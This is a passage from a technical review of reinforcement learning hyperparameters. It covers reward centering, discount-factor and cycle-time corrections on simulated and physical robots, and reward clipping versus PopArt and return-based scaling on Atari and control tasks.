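Dividing 268 by the horizon of 100 gives a reward rate of about 2.7. At the same rate, the values at γ = 0.999 should be near 2,700, but they reached only 1,434. The critic's estimates were probably still rising, although a worse policy would also lower the values.

Without centering, the queueing agent got worse at high discount factors over a broad range of learning rates, but with centering its performance improved up to γ = 1 for a wide range of η. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward clearly changed the uncentered agent's learning curves, while the centered agent learned at about the same speed whatever the shift.

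Small tasks with neural networks gave similar results. When the task was to hold a pendulum upright, ordinary deep Q-learning performed worse at discount factors above 0.9, but the centered version did not. In a continuing version of the game Catch, an agent with a linear critic performed well at high discount factors without centering, but shifting every reward by −2 made it perform worse. The shift had no visible effect on the centered agent.

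Centering would also make it easier to change the discount factor during training. In the three-state loop, going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ordinary value of A from 11.07 to 101.01, and the critic has to relearn it. The centered value only falls from 1.07 to 1.01. Naik and colleagues suggest an agent that starts with a low discount factor to learn quickly and raises it later, but they did not build one.

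### Where large tasks still get worse near 1

Naik and colleagues' results suggest that, with centering, γ mainly affects how fast an agent learns and no longer how well it ends up performing. Wan and colleagues found that this holds only in part on larger tasks. They added the TD-error version of centering to all four agents and repeated both experiments. Wan also worked on *Reward Centering*. The table shows the results for SAC. In the centered columns, the baseline is centered SAC at γ = 0.99 with no offset.

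| SAC on | γ from 0.99 to 0.999 | Same, centered | Rewards +100 | Same, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, resets | −68% | −9% | −114% | −3% |
| Ant, resets | −9% | −4% | −85% | −2% |
| HalfCheetah, resets | −9% | +2% | −55% | 0% |
| HumanoidStandup, no resets | −56% | −51% | −44% | 0% |
| Ant, no resets | −41% | −41% | +9% | −10% |
| Swimmer, no resets | +685% | +63% | −12% | +87% |

Centering removed the harm from offsets almost everywhere. It also removed most of the harm from the higher discount factor in tasks with fixed resets, although PPO still lost 14 percent on Ant and 7 percent on Humanoid. In tasks without resets, the losses often stayed as large as before. Even with centering, DDPG lost 25 percent at γ = 0.999 and 61 percent at γ = 1 when it controlled Humanoid's resets itself.

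Wan and colleagues suspect that the tasks without resets were too hard for these agents even at 0.99, and that a longer horizon makes them harder still. Their other experiments support the first point. In Swimmer, for example, the angle of the robot's tip could drift without limit, so the agent kept reaching states unlike any it had trained on. Converting the angles to a fixed range raised SAC's result by about 1,000 percent. Subtracting a constant does not fix that kind of problem or make the relative values h(s) easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with PPO, in which long-horizon values were harder for a network to represent, also suggest that a longer horizon makes learning harder.

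Centering also helped at the usual settings. In a separate experiment with 1 million steps per run, the average improvement over the 15 tasks was 51 percent for DDPG, 22 percent for TD3, 158 percent for SAC and 9 percent for PPO. SAC's average falls to 7 percent without Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273 percent.

The comparison is also slightly biased toward centering. Wan and colleagues reported the best setting for each agent on each task, choosing from 15 combinations of discount factor and step size for the centered agents but only two discount factors for the ordinary ones. The best of 15 noisy averages tends to be higher than the best of two, so some of the gains of a few percent could be due to chance. On Humanoid with resets, centering raised the reward rate by 110 percent for TD3 and 58 percent for SAC, which is too much to explain this way.

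The step size for r̄ is a new hyperparameter that may need tuning. In preliminary PPO experiments on six MuJoCo robots, Naik and colleagues used step sizes from 0.00002 on Walker2d to 0.01 on Humanoid, a 500-fold range. Centering improved performance slightly on every robot, most clearly on Humanoid. Farrahi and Mahmood used a simple running average in SAC, and its step size hardly affected the results. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the running average also helped off-policy agents, even though it measures the wrong policy's reward rate, but the TD-error method was better overall.

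The TD-error method has a weakness in deep networks. In a table, an update of αδ changes the prediction by exactly αδ, which is why r̄ stays in step with the values. In a network, one gradient step changes the prediction by some other amount and also changes the predictions for other states. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, measured this gap and found that it grew when they replaced small networks with larger ones. Their fix updates r̄ with the change that actually occurred:

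r̄ ← r̄ + η · average over the batch of [Q_new(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)]

This requires running the batch through the network once more after each update. In an undiscounted agent on the Atari game Breakout, the standard estimate of the reward rate could diverge, and the new update made it more stable. On Pong, with discounting and eight runs per version, Rojas and Lee found that the centered agent scored higher with the new update, although the standard update was also stable. The new update has had little testing on centered agents beyond Pong. PopArt can also absorb an offset, because it subtracts a running average from the critic's targets as well as rescaling them.

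### A deep Q-learning agent that needed a negative offset

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* found that an offset can also help an agent trained with double deep Q-learning. The agent chooses the population size of a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of n bits by testing candidates. At each iteration, the reward is the improvement in the best candidate minus the number of candidates tested. The task is episodic because a run ends when the algorithm finds the string.

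The agent tended to get stuck on the smallest population. The study added a constant between −5 and 5 to every reward. It then measured the average number of candidates the best learned policies needed, divided by n, so lower is better.

| Constant added | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 6.81 | 8.61 |
| 0 | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| −3 | 5.42 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.52 | 6.12 |
| Rule derived from theory | 5.83 | 6.28 |

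The proposed explanation is that the negative shift encourages exploration. It lowers the true values, so the untrained network's predictions are too optimistic. When the agent tries an action, the prediction for that action falls, and untried actions look better. Consistent with this, the learned policy changed much more during training with a shift of −3 than without one. A second explanation is possible because the task is episodic. The shift subtracts 3 points for every iteration, which favours larger populations that finish in fewer iterations. This would counter the agent's usual mistake of choosing the smallest population.

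Wan and colleagues' results offer some support for the exploration account in tasks where shifting the rewards cannot change the ranking of policies. Subtracting 100 from every reward helped in only four of their 60 combinations, and all four involved tasks without resets, where agents often get stuck for lack of exploration. SAC gained 26 percent on the Ant version and 244 percent on the erratic Swimmer.

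The best shift grew with problem size, from −3 at n = 100 to −5 at n = 300. To avoid tuning it each time, the study computes the shift from the average and quartiles of early rewards, multiplied by 0.0052, a factor chosen in a few trials.

The shift also changed which discount factor worked best. The study measured how far the agent lagged behind a simplified version of the theoretical rule over all of training. At n = 100 without a shift, this gap shrank from 4.3 at γ = 0.99 to 1.0 at γ = 1. With the automatic shift, it was 0.3 at γ = 0.99 but rose to 3.0 at 0.995 and 4.3 at γ = 1. An engineer who tuned the discount factor before adding the shift would have picked a value near 1, where the shifted agent learned much worse than at 0.99.

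## Robots and plants: changing how often the agent acts

The discount factor γ applies once per action, not once per second. A robot that chooses an action every 40 milliseconds with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 4 seconds. Shortening the time between actions, called the cycle time, to 20 milliseconds keeps the horizon at 100 steps but reduces it to 2 seconds. The weight of a reward 4 seconds away then drops from 0.37 to 0.13. Repeating each action for several frames, as Atari agents do, also changes the horizon in seconds. Simulated benchmarks usually come with a cycle time already set, but the engineer of a new physical robot has to choose one.

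The discount has a simple correction. Two steps of 20 milliseconds should discount as much as one step of 40, so the new factor multiplied by itself must equal 0.99, which gives 0.995. In general,

γ′ = γ^(new step / old step)

The size of the return changes too. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright. With 20-millisecond steps instead of 40, it earns 200 points in a 4-second episode instead of 100 for the same behaviour. *Investigating Two Policy Gradient Methods Under Different Time Discretizations* (Farrahi, 2021), a University of Alberta thesis, gives two ways to keep returns comparable. The engineer can multiply each reward by the cycle time, or run the simulator at one fine time step and add up the rewards between actions. The table shows what happens when the engineer makes only some of the changes.

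| Setting | γ | Reward per step | Horizon | Largest discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms, original | 0.99 | 1 | 4 s | 100 |
| 20 ms, nothing adjusted | 0.99 | 1 | 2 s | 100 |
| 20 ms, only γ adjusted | 0.995 | 1 | 4 s | 200 |
| 20 ms, only the reward adjusted | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 s | 50 |
| 20 ms, both adjusted | 0.995 | 0.5 | 4 s | 100 |

Adjusting only γ therefore has the same effect on the critic's targets as doubling the reward scale.

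Multiplying by the cycle time suits rewards that the robot earns continuously. A bonus for reaching a goal arrives once however often the robot acts, so it should not be scaled. Farrahi's simulated arm earns rewards for reducing its distance to a target, and these add up to the same total whatever the length of the time step. But Farrahi had to rescale the arm's penalties for using electricity and for a stuck joint.

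Even with both corrections, a shorter cycle time makes the critic harder to train well, because an action that lasts half as long changes the return by about half as much. If taking the wrong action for 40 milliseconds lowers a return of 100 by 1 point, taking it for 4 milliseconds lowers the return by about 0.1. Farrahi traces this observation to a 1994 paper by Baird, who showed that the values of different actions move closer together as the cycle time shrinks, so noise and approximation errors do more harm.

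### PPO at five cycle times

Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tested how changing the cycle time affects PPO and SAC. Their main task was a simulated two-jointed arm that has 2.4 seconds to bring its fingertip to a target. The physics always ran in steps of 2 milliseconds, and the agent held each action for 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 milliseconds. They ran each setting 30 times.

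With its standard settings, including γ = 0.99, PPO learned nothing useful at a cycle time of 4 milliseconds. Short cycle times lowered its final score, and long ones slowed its learning.

The batch size was probably the main cause. PPO collects a fixed number of steps, 2,000 here, before each update of its networks. With a 4-millisecond cycle, 2,000 steps are only 8 seconds of experience, or little more than three episodes. With a 64-millisecond cycle they are 128 seconds, so PPO updates rarely. Farrahi and Mahmood searched over the batch size and the mini-batch size (the number of steps in each gradient update) and left γ at 0.99. Scores rose substantially at every cycle time, and shorter cycle times now tended to score best.

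The best batch sizes in the search were 8,000 steps at 8 milliseconds, 4,000 at 16, 2,000 at 32 and 1,000 at 64, each of which is 64 seconds of experience. At 4 milliseconds the best was also 8,000 steps, which is 32 seconds, but the search did not include anything larger.

Farrahi and Mahmood therefore recommend keeping the duration of a batch constant. If the cycle time halves, both the batch and the mini-batch should double. For the discount factor they propose

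γ′ = min(γ, γ^(new step / old step))

and the same for λ, a setting that determines how many real rewards PPO's advantage estimate uses before it relies on the critic. The formula applies the usual correction when the cycle time gets longer, and leaves γ alone when it gets shorter.

This asymmetric rule came from the experiments. The full correction would have raised γ to 0.9975 at 4 milliseconds, but it lowered the scores at 4 and 8 milliseconds for almost every batch size. Leaving γ uncorrected lowered the scores at 32 and 64 milliseconds. Farrahi and Mahmood suspect that the full correction makes the updates noisier at short cycle times, because each advantage estimate then draws on more samples. Alternatively, the 1.6-second horizon given by γ = 0.99 at 16 milliseconds may already have been too long for this task. The full correction would then keep the horizon too long, and any rule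 that shortened it would look good. Their results with SAC suggest this second explanation.

They also tried the PPO rule on a second simulated task, in which a sliding base has to balance two linked poles for up to 16 seconds. The standard settings again failed at 4 milliseconds. The rule restored learning at that cycle time but gave slightly lower final scores at long cycle times. They did not try the full correction on this task.

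### SAC and the wrong starting value

SAC learned the reaching task at every cycle time with its standard settings, although at 4 and 8 milliseconds its score dropped sharply early in training before recovering. Applying the correction to the usual γ = 0.99 made SAC more sensitive to the cycle time, improving results at long cycle times and worsening them at short ones.

Farrahi and Mahmood found the reason by training SAC with 12 discount factors between 0.276 and 1 at each cycle time. The table lists the best discount factor at each cycle time. Two calculated columns show the horizon it implies and the value that the correction predicts from the best one at 16 milliseconds.

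| Cycle time | Horizon at γ = 0.99 | Best γ | Horizon at best γ | Predicted from 0.851 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 0.4 s | 0.961 | 0.10 s | 0.961 |
| 8 ms | 0.8 s | 0.923 | 0.10 s | 0.923 |
| 16 ms | 1.6 s | 0.851 | 0.11 s | 0.851 |
| 32 ms | 3.2 s | 0.851 | 0.21 s | 0.725 |
| 64 ms | 6.4 s | 0.851 | 0.43 s | 0.526 |

From 4 to 16 milliseconds, the correction predicts the best value to within the spacing of the search. It failed in the experiment because it started from 0.99, which was far too high for this task. At 32 and 64 milliseconds, its predictions are too low. The search included those values, but higher ones did better. With γ = 0.526, a reward two steps away has a weight of only 0.28.

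The balancing task needed the opposite change. Its best γ at a 16-millisecond cycle time was 0.9987, a horizon of about 12 seconds, while the same algorithm at the same cycle time did best on reaching with a horizon of a tenth of a second. The default γ of 0.99 gave a horizon roughly 15 times too long for reaching and 8 times too short for balancing. It especially hurt balancing at 4 and 8 milliseconds, where the horizon fell below one second.

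For SAC, Farrahi and Mahmood propose tuning γ once, at one cycle time, and then either applying the correction or keeping the tuned value. On the reaching task, both options beat the default, and the correction did slightly better at short cycle times and slightly worse at long ones. On the balancing task, the correction added little. Most of the benefit came from the initial tuning, which the engineer still has to do for each new task.

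### Testing the rules on a real arm

Farrahi and Mahmood then tried both sets of rules on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The arm used two of its joints and had 4 seconds to reach a target. PPO worked well when it acted every 40 milliseconds and used a batch of 400 steps. At 10 milliseconds, the same batch covers only 4 seconds, or one episode, and PPO learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Following the rule, they raised the batch to 1,600 steps and the mini-batch from 10 to 40. The final score recovered fully, though learning was a little slower than at 40 milliseconds. They ran each setting five times, for 100 minutes per run.

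The rule mattered less when the original batch was large. With a batch of 2,000 steps, unadjusted PPO did about as well at 10 milliseconds as at 40. But an engineer would probably have preferred the batch of 400, because PPO learned faster with it at 40 milliseconds.

The SAC test lengthened the cycle time instead, from 40 to 120 milliseconds. The best γ at 40 milliseconds was about 0.923. At 120 milliseconds, the default of 0.99 lowered the score, keeping 0.923 recovered part of the loss, and the corrected value of 0.786 recovered nearly all of it. But the correction had done harm at long cycle times on the simulated arm, so neither keeping γ nor correcting it is safe everywhere.

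Farrahi notes that the same runs were used to choose the best γ at 40 milliseconds and to score it, which tends to inflate the score. Discount factors from about 0.85 to 0.995 gave similar results on the arm at 40 milliseconds, so the task was fairly insensitive to γ. SAC's updates took 10 to 15 milliseconds each, and the experiment kept cycle times at 40 milliseconds or more so that the updates would fit comfortably within a cycle. The hardware evidence therefore covers only shorter cycle times for PPO and only longer ones for SAC.

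### Thirty random settings on physical robots

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) changed seven settings at once, whereas the cycle-time experiments change one or two at a time. The paper compared PPO, DDPG, TRPO (a predecessor of PPO) and soft Q-learning (a predecessor of SAC with the same kind of entropy bonus) on six tasks with three commercial robots: the UR5, a single motor, and a wheeled base derived from the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

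To account for the cycle time, they multiplied every reward by it and sampled the discount factor's horizon relative to episode length, from 10 steps to about 32 episodes. For a 100-step episode, this gives γ from 0.9 to 0.9997.

For each algorithm, they drew 30 random configurations and ran each once on two reaching tasks, one with the arm and one with the motor. Every algorithm's results ranged from effective behaviour to no learning. For example, PPO's average return on the arm ranged from −134 to 177. The best configuration on one task was often mediocre or poor on the other, as shown by the ranks below, which come from the paper's full lists of results.

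| Algorithm | Best on the arm: rank on the motor | Best on the motor: rank on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 17th of 30 | 22nd of 30 |
| PPO | 3rd | 24th |
| Soft Q-learning | 12th | 26th |
| DDPG | 23rd | 2nd |

The PPO configuration that ranked first on the motor earned −49 on the arm, well below most other configurations. Some of this change in ranking is due to chance, because each configuration had only one run per task. When Mahmood and colleagues repeated four configurations of each algorithm with five different network initialisations, scores usually varied less between initialisations than between configurations.

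The lists also suggest that reward scale may have affected soft Q-learning. It was one of the algorithm's seven settings and ranged from 1 to 100. Seven of the 30 configurations had a reward scale below 2. All seven finished among the worst nine on the motor, and none made the top 12 on the arm. This is consistent with the entropy bonus, since small rewards leave the policy close to random. The other six settings varied too, so the pattern is only suggestive.

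Scores on the two tasks were still positively correlated for all four algorithms, significantly so for all but TRPO. When Mahmood and colleagues used the best configurations from the arm on the four remaining tasks, TRPO, PPO and soft Q-learning learned on every task they were tried on, while DDPG did badly. A configuration from another robot can therefore be a reasonable starting point. But simple hand-written controllers beat the trained agents on most tasks, sometimes by a wide margin.

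### A water plant with no discount factor

If the discount factor were the main reason for this sensitivity, removing it should make actor-critic agents much easier to tune. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 33,000 experiments on a problem without a discount factor.

The problem comes from a drinking water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, where a pump drives water through the filters to clean them. A standard PID controller sets the pump's speed from the error in the water flow. Three numbers, called gains, set how strongly it responds to the error's current size, accumulated sum and rate of change. In each round, the agent picks the three gains, a simulator based on the plant's data runs the controller for 55 seconds, and the agent receives one reward. Its choice doesn't affect later rounds, so there are no future rewards to discount and the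 critic only has to predict the immediate reward.

The rewards were already normalised to roughly between −1 and 0. A larger error lowers the reward, and the error counts five times as much when flow is more than 5 percent above the target.

Tuning still mattered a lot. At a learning rate of 0.01, SAC and a plain actor-critic agent, both with the common Gaussian policy, scored well with little variation between runs. At 0.03, some runs of the plain agent failed when it relied only on its critic. At 0.09, that agent collapsed and SAC's results varied widely. Raising SAC's temperature, the weight it gives to entropy, also lowered its scores considerably, so the temperature still needed tuning even with normalised rewards. DDPG did well with very few of the combinations of settings tested.

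Shah and colleagues identify errors in the critic as a major cause. A larger critic network made the results more consistent at every learning rate. So did mixing the actual reward into the actor's update, with the best results at about 90 percent reward and 10 percent critic. PPO, which needs no learned critic in a one-step problem, was among the most reliable algorithms.

They also trained the critic before each actor update until its mean squared error fell below 0.001 or it had made 100 updates. With one critic update and ten actor updates per step, the variation between runs was 11 times as large for Gaussian policies. The 0.001 threshold depends on the reward scale, however. If every reward were ten times larger, the same relative accuracy would correspond to an error of 0.1, and an agent that kept the old threshold would use far more computation to train its critic.

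The shape of the policy's distribution mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The beta distribution, which cannot produce an action outside the allowed range, gave the best results but generally needed many actor updates per step. The usual distribution in SAC, a Gaussian squashed into the allowed range, did poorly.

These results rule out the discount factor as the whole explanation, but they do not measure how much it contributes in ordinary tasks. Shah and colleagues studied how much a small change in a setting alters the score within one problem, not how well one setting works across many tasks. They did not vary the reward scale, and they expect multi-step tasks to add other difficulties, including shifting critic targets and noisier returns.

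### What retuning costs on hardware

A robot, unlike a simulator, cannot run faster than real time or in many copies. In the 2018 benchmark, one run on the arm took about 3 hours, so testing 30 configurations of one algorithm took 90 hours. The search over all four algorithms on the two reaching tasks comes to about 450 of the study's more than 950 hours of robot time.

Tuning the discount factor alone also takes a lot of robot time. Farrahi and Mahmood tried six values for SAC on the real arm at one cycle time, with ten 33-minute runs per value, which took about 33 hours. Repeating that search at five cycle times would take about a week of continuous running. Their rules are meant to avoid this repeated search, but their real-robot experiments still took 75 hours in total.

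Bad settings can also wear out or damage the machine. With many of its configurations, soft Q-learning explored so aggressively that the motor often overheated and overnight experiments failed. The wheeled robots occasionally needed someone to untangle their cables, so they could not run unattended until Mahmood and colleagues put a computer on board. The UR5 ran for days without help.

A water plant allows even less trial and error. In the study by Shah and colleagues, one run consists of 5,000 rounds of 55 seconds, or about 76 hours of continuous pumping. Doing 33,000 such runs on the real pump would take almost 290 years, and many rounds would push the flow far from its target. They built their simulator because tuning a live system is costly and often impractical. But the simulated plant never changes, while real equipment degrades and operating conditions shift, so settings that worked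 in the simulator may need retuning on the plant.

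## Atari settings moved to 28 control tasks

Retuning on hardware is expensive, so settings that work on many tasks are attractive. Atari researchers seemed to have found some. In 2015, DQN learned to play a wide range of games with a single set of hyperparameters. It clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used one fixed discount factor for all games. Both choices became standard on Atari.

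Hessel and colleagues tested whether such choices also work outside Atari. They built an agent that adjusts its reward scale and discount factor during training, and compared it with agents that use the standard settings. They then ran both kinds of agent on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them.

### How clipping changes the goal

Clipping turns any reward above 1 into 1 and any reward below −1 into −1. This limits the size of the returns, so one learning rate can work for many games.

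The drawback is that clipping changes the agent's goal. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet far less. After clipping, each counts as 1, so three pellets are worth more than one ghost. If every nonzero reward in a game is at least 1 in size, the clipped return is a count of scoring events, with each penalty counted as −1.

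The effect of clipping depends on the game. Pong is unaffected because its rewards are never larger than 1. In many other games, scoring frequently is a good way to get a high score. Clipping even helps in Asterix, where the score counter's reset causes a one-step penalty of a million points that becomes −1. But Schaul and colleagues note that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve because the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

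Clipping also shrinks only large rewards. A reward of 0.001 stays at 0.001, so clipping doesn't help on tasks with very small rewards.

### PopArt and its correction to the last layer

PopArt keeps the real rewards and changes the units in which the critic learns. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed it so that DQN could do without clipping. For every training target Y, it updates a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ:

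μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here β is a small step size and ν is the running mean of the squared targets. The network outputs a normalised value n(s), and the prediction in real points is V(s) = μ + σ·n(s). Training moves n(s) towards (Y − μ)/σ, so the errors are about the same size whether a game gives rewards of single points or thousands.

Rescaling alone would change the prediction for every state whenever μ or σ changed. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the network outputs 2 for some state, so the critic predicts 2 points. If the agent then finds larger rewards, and μ rises to 5 and σ to 10, the same output would mean 5 + 10 × 2 = 25 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state.

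PopArt prevents this by changing the weights w and the bias b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

w ← wσ/σ′

b ← (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

where μ′ and σ′ are the new statistics. If the weights contributed 1.5 to the old output and the bias 0.5, they now contribute 0.15 and (0.5 − 5)/10 = −0.45. The new output is −0.3, and the prediction is 5 + 10 × (−0.3) = 2, as before. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

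PopArt also updates its statistics before the network learns from a target, so an unusually large target has already increased σ by then. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that the normalised target cannot exceed √((1−β)/β) in absolute value, whatever the reward. This limit is about 100 at β = 0.0001 and about 58 at 0.0003, the value Hessel and colleagues used.

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem in which a network reads a number in binary and outputs its value. Most numbers were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a small learning rate, which limited the disruption from the rare large targets but made learning very slow between them. Rescaling without the last-layer correction allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but the error jumped after every large target because the change of scale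 shifted all the other predictions. PopArt used the same higher learning rate and avoided the jumps. RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales gradients much as Adam does, gave almost the same results as plain gradient descent.

They also proved that, for plain gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to leaving the network's output in real units and dividing the updates of all layers below the last by σ². Multiplying rewards by c makes those layers' gradients grow by a factor of c², which this division cancels.

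They then trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games and took the median gradient size during training for each game. The medians of the middle 95 percent of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt. With raw rewards, a learning rate that suits one game is therefore far too large or too small for others.

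PopArt's final score was at least as high as clipping's on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4 percent in PopArt's favour and the mean difference was 34 percent, so the two methods were about equal on a typical game, but PopArt gained a lot on some. PopArt raised the score on Frostbite from less than half the human level to nearly human, but substantially lowered the scores on Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

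Better-looking play did not always raise the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the agent trained on clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards in roughly the next dozen seconds, so even the agent that saw the true rewards could be too short-sighted.

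### Learning the discount factor during training

Hessel and colleagues chose the discount factor γ automatically using meta-gradients, a method Xu and colleagues published in 2018. The agent's update is a differentiable function of γ, so the agent can compute how a slightly different γ would have changed its weights and whether that change would have helped.

The agent first makes an ordinary update, which depends on γ:

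w′ = w + Δw(γ)

It then collects new experience with the updated weights w′ and measures the result, J′, in a way that does not use the learned γ as its goal. Finally it applies the chain rule and adjusts γ:

γ ← γ + κ · (∂J′/∂w′) · (∂w′/∂γ)

where κ is another learning rate. The first derivative measures how the new result depends on the weights, and the second how the weights depended on γ.

For example, an agent has two actions and picks each half the time. One action earns 1 point immediately and loses 2 points two steps later, and the other earns nothing. At γ = 0.5, the first action has a return of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent makes it more likely, although its undiscounted total is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no critic, the gap between the two preferences goes from 0 to 0.05. With γ = 0.51, the gap would be about 0.002 smaller.

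On new data, the agent tries the first action again and measures an undiscounted return of −1. A smaller gap would therefore have been better, and a higher γ would have produced one. The two derivatives are −0.49 and −0.2, so their product is about +0.1 and γ increases. Once γ passes 0.707, the discounted return 1 − 2γ² becomes negative and ordinary updates start to discourage the action.

Xu and colleagues had measured the result with a second discount factor, which they tuned by hand. Hessel and colleagues set this second factor to 1, which leaves the return undiscounted, to find out whether the method could replace manual tuning completely. The method still has settings of its own, including its learning rate (0.001) and the length of the new experience (15 steps). Because only 15 steps of real rewards are used, anything that happens later can affect γ only through the critic's prediction.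 The method also adjusted λ.

### Four Atari habits on 57 games

Hessel and colleagues trained A2C agents for 200 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, with eight seeds per game, and compared them by median human-normalised score across games. The complete adaptive agent used PopArt and a learned discount factor. It also chose how many times to repeat each action, up to six, whereas the usual Atari agent repeats every action four times. It learned directly from the colour screen using an LSTM, a network with memory, while the usual agent receives four small grey images at once.

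They then replaced the adaptive agent's components one at a time, either with the standard Atari choice or with no special treatment. This lets us judge each component separately, at least on Atari.

Training without a discount produced very poor results overall. The agent still used PopArt, so large returns alone cannot explain the failure. It did well on a few games, and in Bowling it outscored Rainbow and Ape-X, two of the strongest agents of the time. A fixed, tuned discount did much better across the games, and the learned discount was slightly better still.

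The adaptive agent learned very different discount factors on different games. In Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, the effective horizon rose to almost 1,000 steps or more. In Surround and Double Dunk, it shrank during training. If each action lasts four frames, a horizon of 1,000 steps is a little over a minute of play, compared with about 7 seconds at γ = 0.99. These differences suggest that using one fixed discount for every game is a compromise, but they do not show that the learned values were the best ones. Testing that would have required trying several fixed discounts on each game.

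Learning from unscaled rewards also failed, even though the agent used RMSProp and limited the size of each gradient. PopArt improved results a lot, but clipping the rewards was clearly better overall. PopArt won by a wide margin on several games, including Centipede, where the agent trained on clipped rewards got stuck with a poor policy.

In the 2016 experiments with Double DQN, PopArt had performed slightly better than clipping. The two studies used different agents and summarised the scores differently, so the disagreement has no obvious single cause. Hessel and colleagues suspect that clipping does more than fix the scale, because it makes the agent count scoring events, which is a good strategy in many Atari games and may make learning easier.

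Schaul and colleagues' results support this. Clipping rewards considerably raised the mean score of their single-headed agent, even though Adam was already handling the reward scale. If scale was no longer a problem, the gain must have come from clipping changing the agent's goal. Clipping's success on Atari would therefore mislead an engineer who treats it as a neutral way to normalise rewards.

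The other two habits mattered less. Learned action repeats did almost as well as repeating every action four times, and acting on every frame was competitive for the first 100 million frames, after which progress levelled off. The recurrent network that learned from raw screens did better than the usual preprocessing.

### The same agents on 28 control tasks

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated physical tasks in which an agent controls the joints of a body. Its rewards always lie between 0 and 1, and the final score is undiscounted. Hessel and colleagues tested two of their Atari agents on 28 of these tasks, one with all the adaptive components and one with all the standard Atari choices. They changed only what the new tasks required, removing the layers that process images and making the policy output continuous actions. They again used eight seeds.

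The adaptive agent performed much better on average. It did at least as well on all ten tasks where the two agents differed most, and it was rarely worse on the others. It also had a higher average than an A3C agent (a close relative of A2C) that other researchers had tuned for this benchmark, although the tuned agent did better on a few tasks.

Clipping had helped one set of hyperparameters work on dozens of Atari games, but it did nothing on these tasks because every reward was already between −1 and 1. The agent with the Atari settings therefore learned from raw rewards, with no correction for differences in scale between tasks. At γ = 0.99, values are near 100 on a task with rewards close to 1 at every step, and near 1 on a task with rewards of 0.01. PopArt adjusts to both scales.

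The two agents also differed in action repeats and in how they processed observations, which may explain some of the adaptive agent's advantage. Hessel and colleagues did not swap the components one at a time on the control tasks. Repeating an action four times could easily hurt performance when a robot needs fine control. It also stretches the horizon, so that a γ of 0.99 covers about 400 simulation steps instead of 100. The LSTM is a less likely explanation, because in all but one task the current observation contains everything the agent needs to know. The experiment therefore shows that the Atari settings transferred badly as a set, but not how much of the damage came from the fixed discount or the missing reward scaling.

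Hessel and colleagues had also tuned the adaptive agent on Atari games, choosing its learning rate from three values and its entropy weight from two. They chose the learning rate using an early version that had none of the adaptive components. Both settings worked well enough on the control tasks without adjustment. This fits the idea that normalising the critic's targets makes a learning rate easier to reuse, although the experiment did not test that idea separately.

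### Return-based scaling

PopArt introduces a step size β and needs access to the last layer of the network. Schaul and colleagues wanted a method with nothing to tune. Their return-based scaling divides every TD error by a number σ, computed from

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

Here Var(R) is the variance of the rewards and E[G²] is the average squared return. The discount factor has a variance because the agent treats γ as zero on the last step of each episode. The agent computes these quantities from all the data it has seen.

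The second term makes σ change when a constant is added to every reward. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99, and the rewards are random with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then σ is about 1.02. Adding 5 to every reward makes the returns much larger and raises σ to about 14.5. The standard deviation of the rewards stays at 1, so dividing by it would not adjust for the added constant.

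Schaul and colleagues advise against the simpler method of dividing TD errors by their measured typical size, because the errors shrink as the critic improves. Dividing by an ever smaller number would then amplify the remaining noise.

With ten prediction heads, where return-based scaling had brought its large improvement, PopArt did almost as well by some measures, but its median score was much lower. It was also less stable on Asterix. Because PopArt follows recent returns, the million-point penalty caused large jumps in its scale, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Return-based scaling uses all past data, so its scale barely moved, but this also makes it adjust late when an improving policy starts to earn much larger returns.

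Rescaling errors does not remove an offset from the values themselves. In Skiing, where every step brings a large negative reward, the critic took up to 500 million frames to learn this offset. Schaul and colleagues tried initializing the bias of the critic's output to the average return. The agent then learned sooner and passed the human level after about 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, an earlier agent that reached human level on all 57 games. They ran three seeds per setting and call the result preliminary.

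All these experiments used a purely value-based agent with no entropy bonus. Schaul and colleagues expect their method to make it easier to balance the critic's loss against other terms, including an entropy bonus, but they did not test this. The evidence therefore does not directly cover actor-critic agents.

### Back to fixed scales for six games

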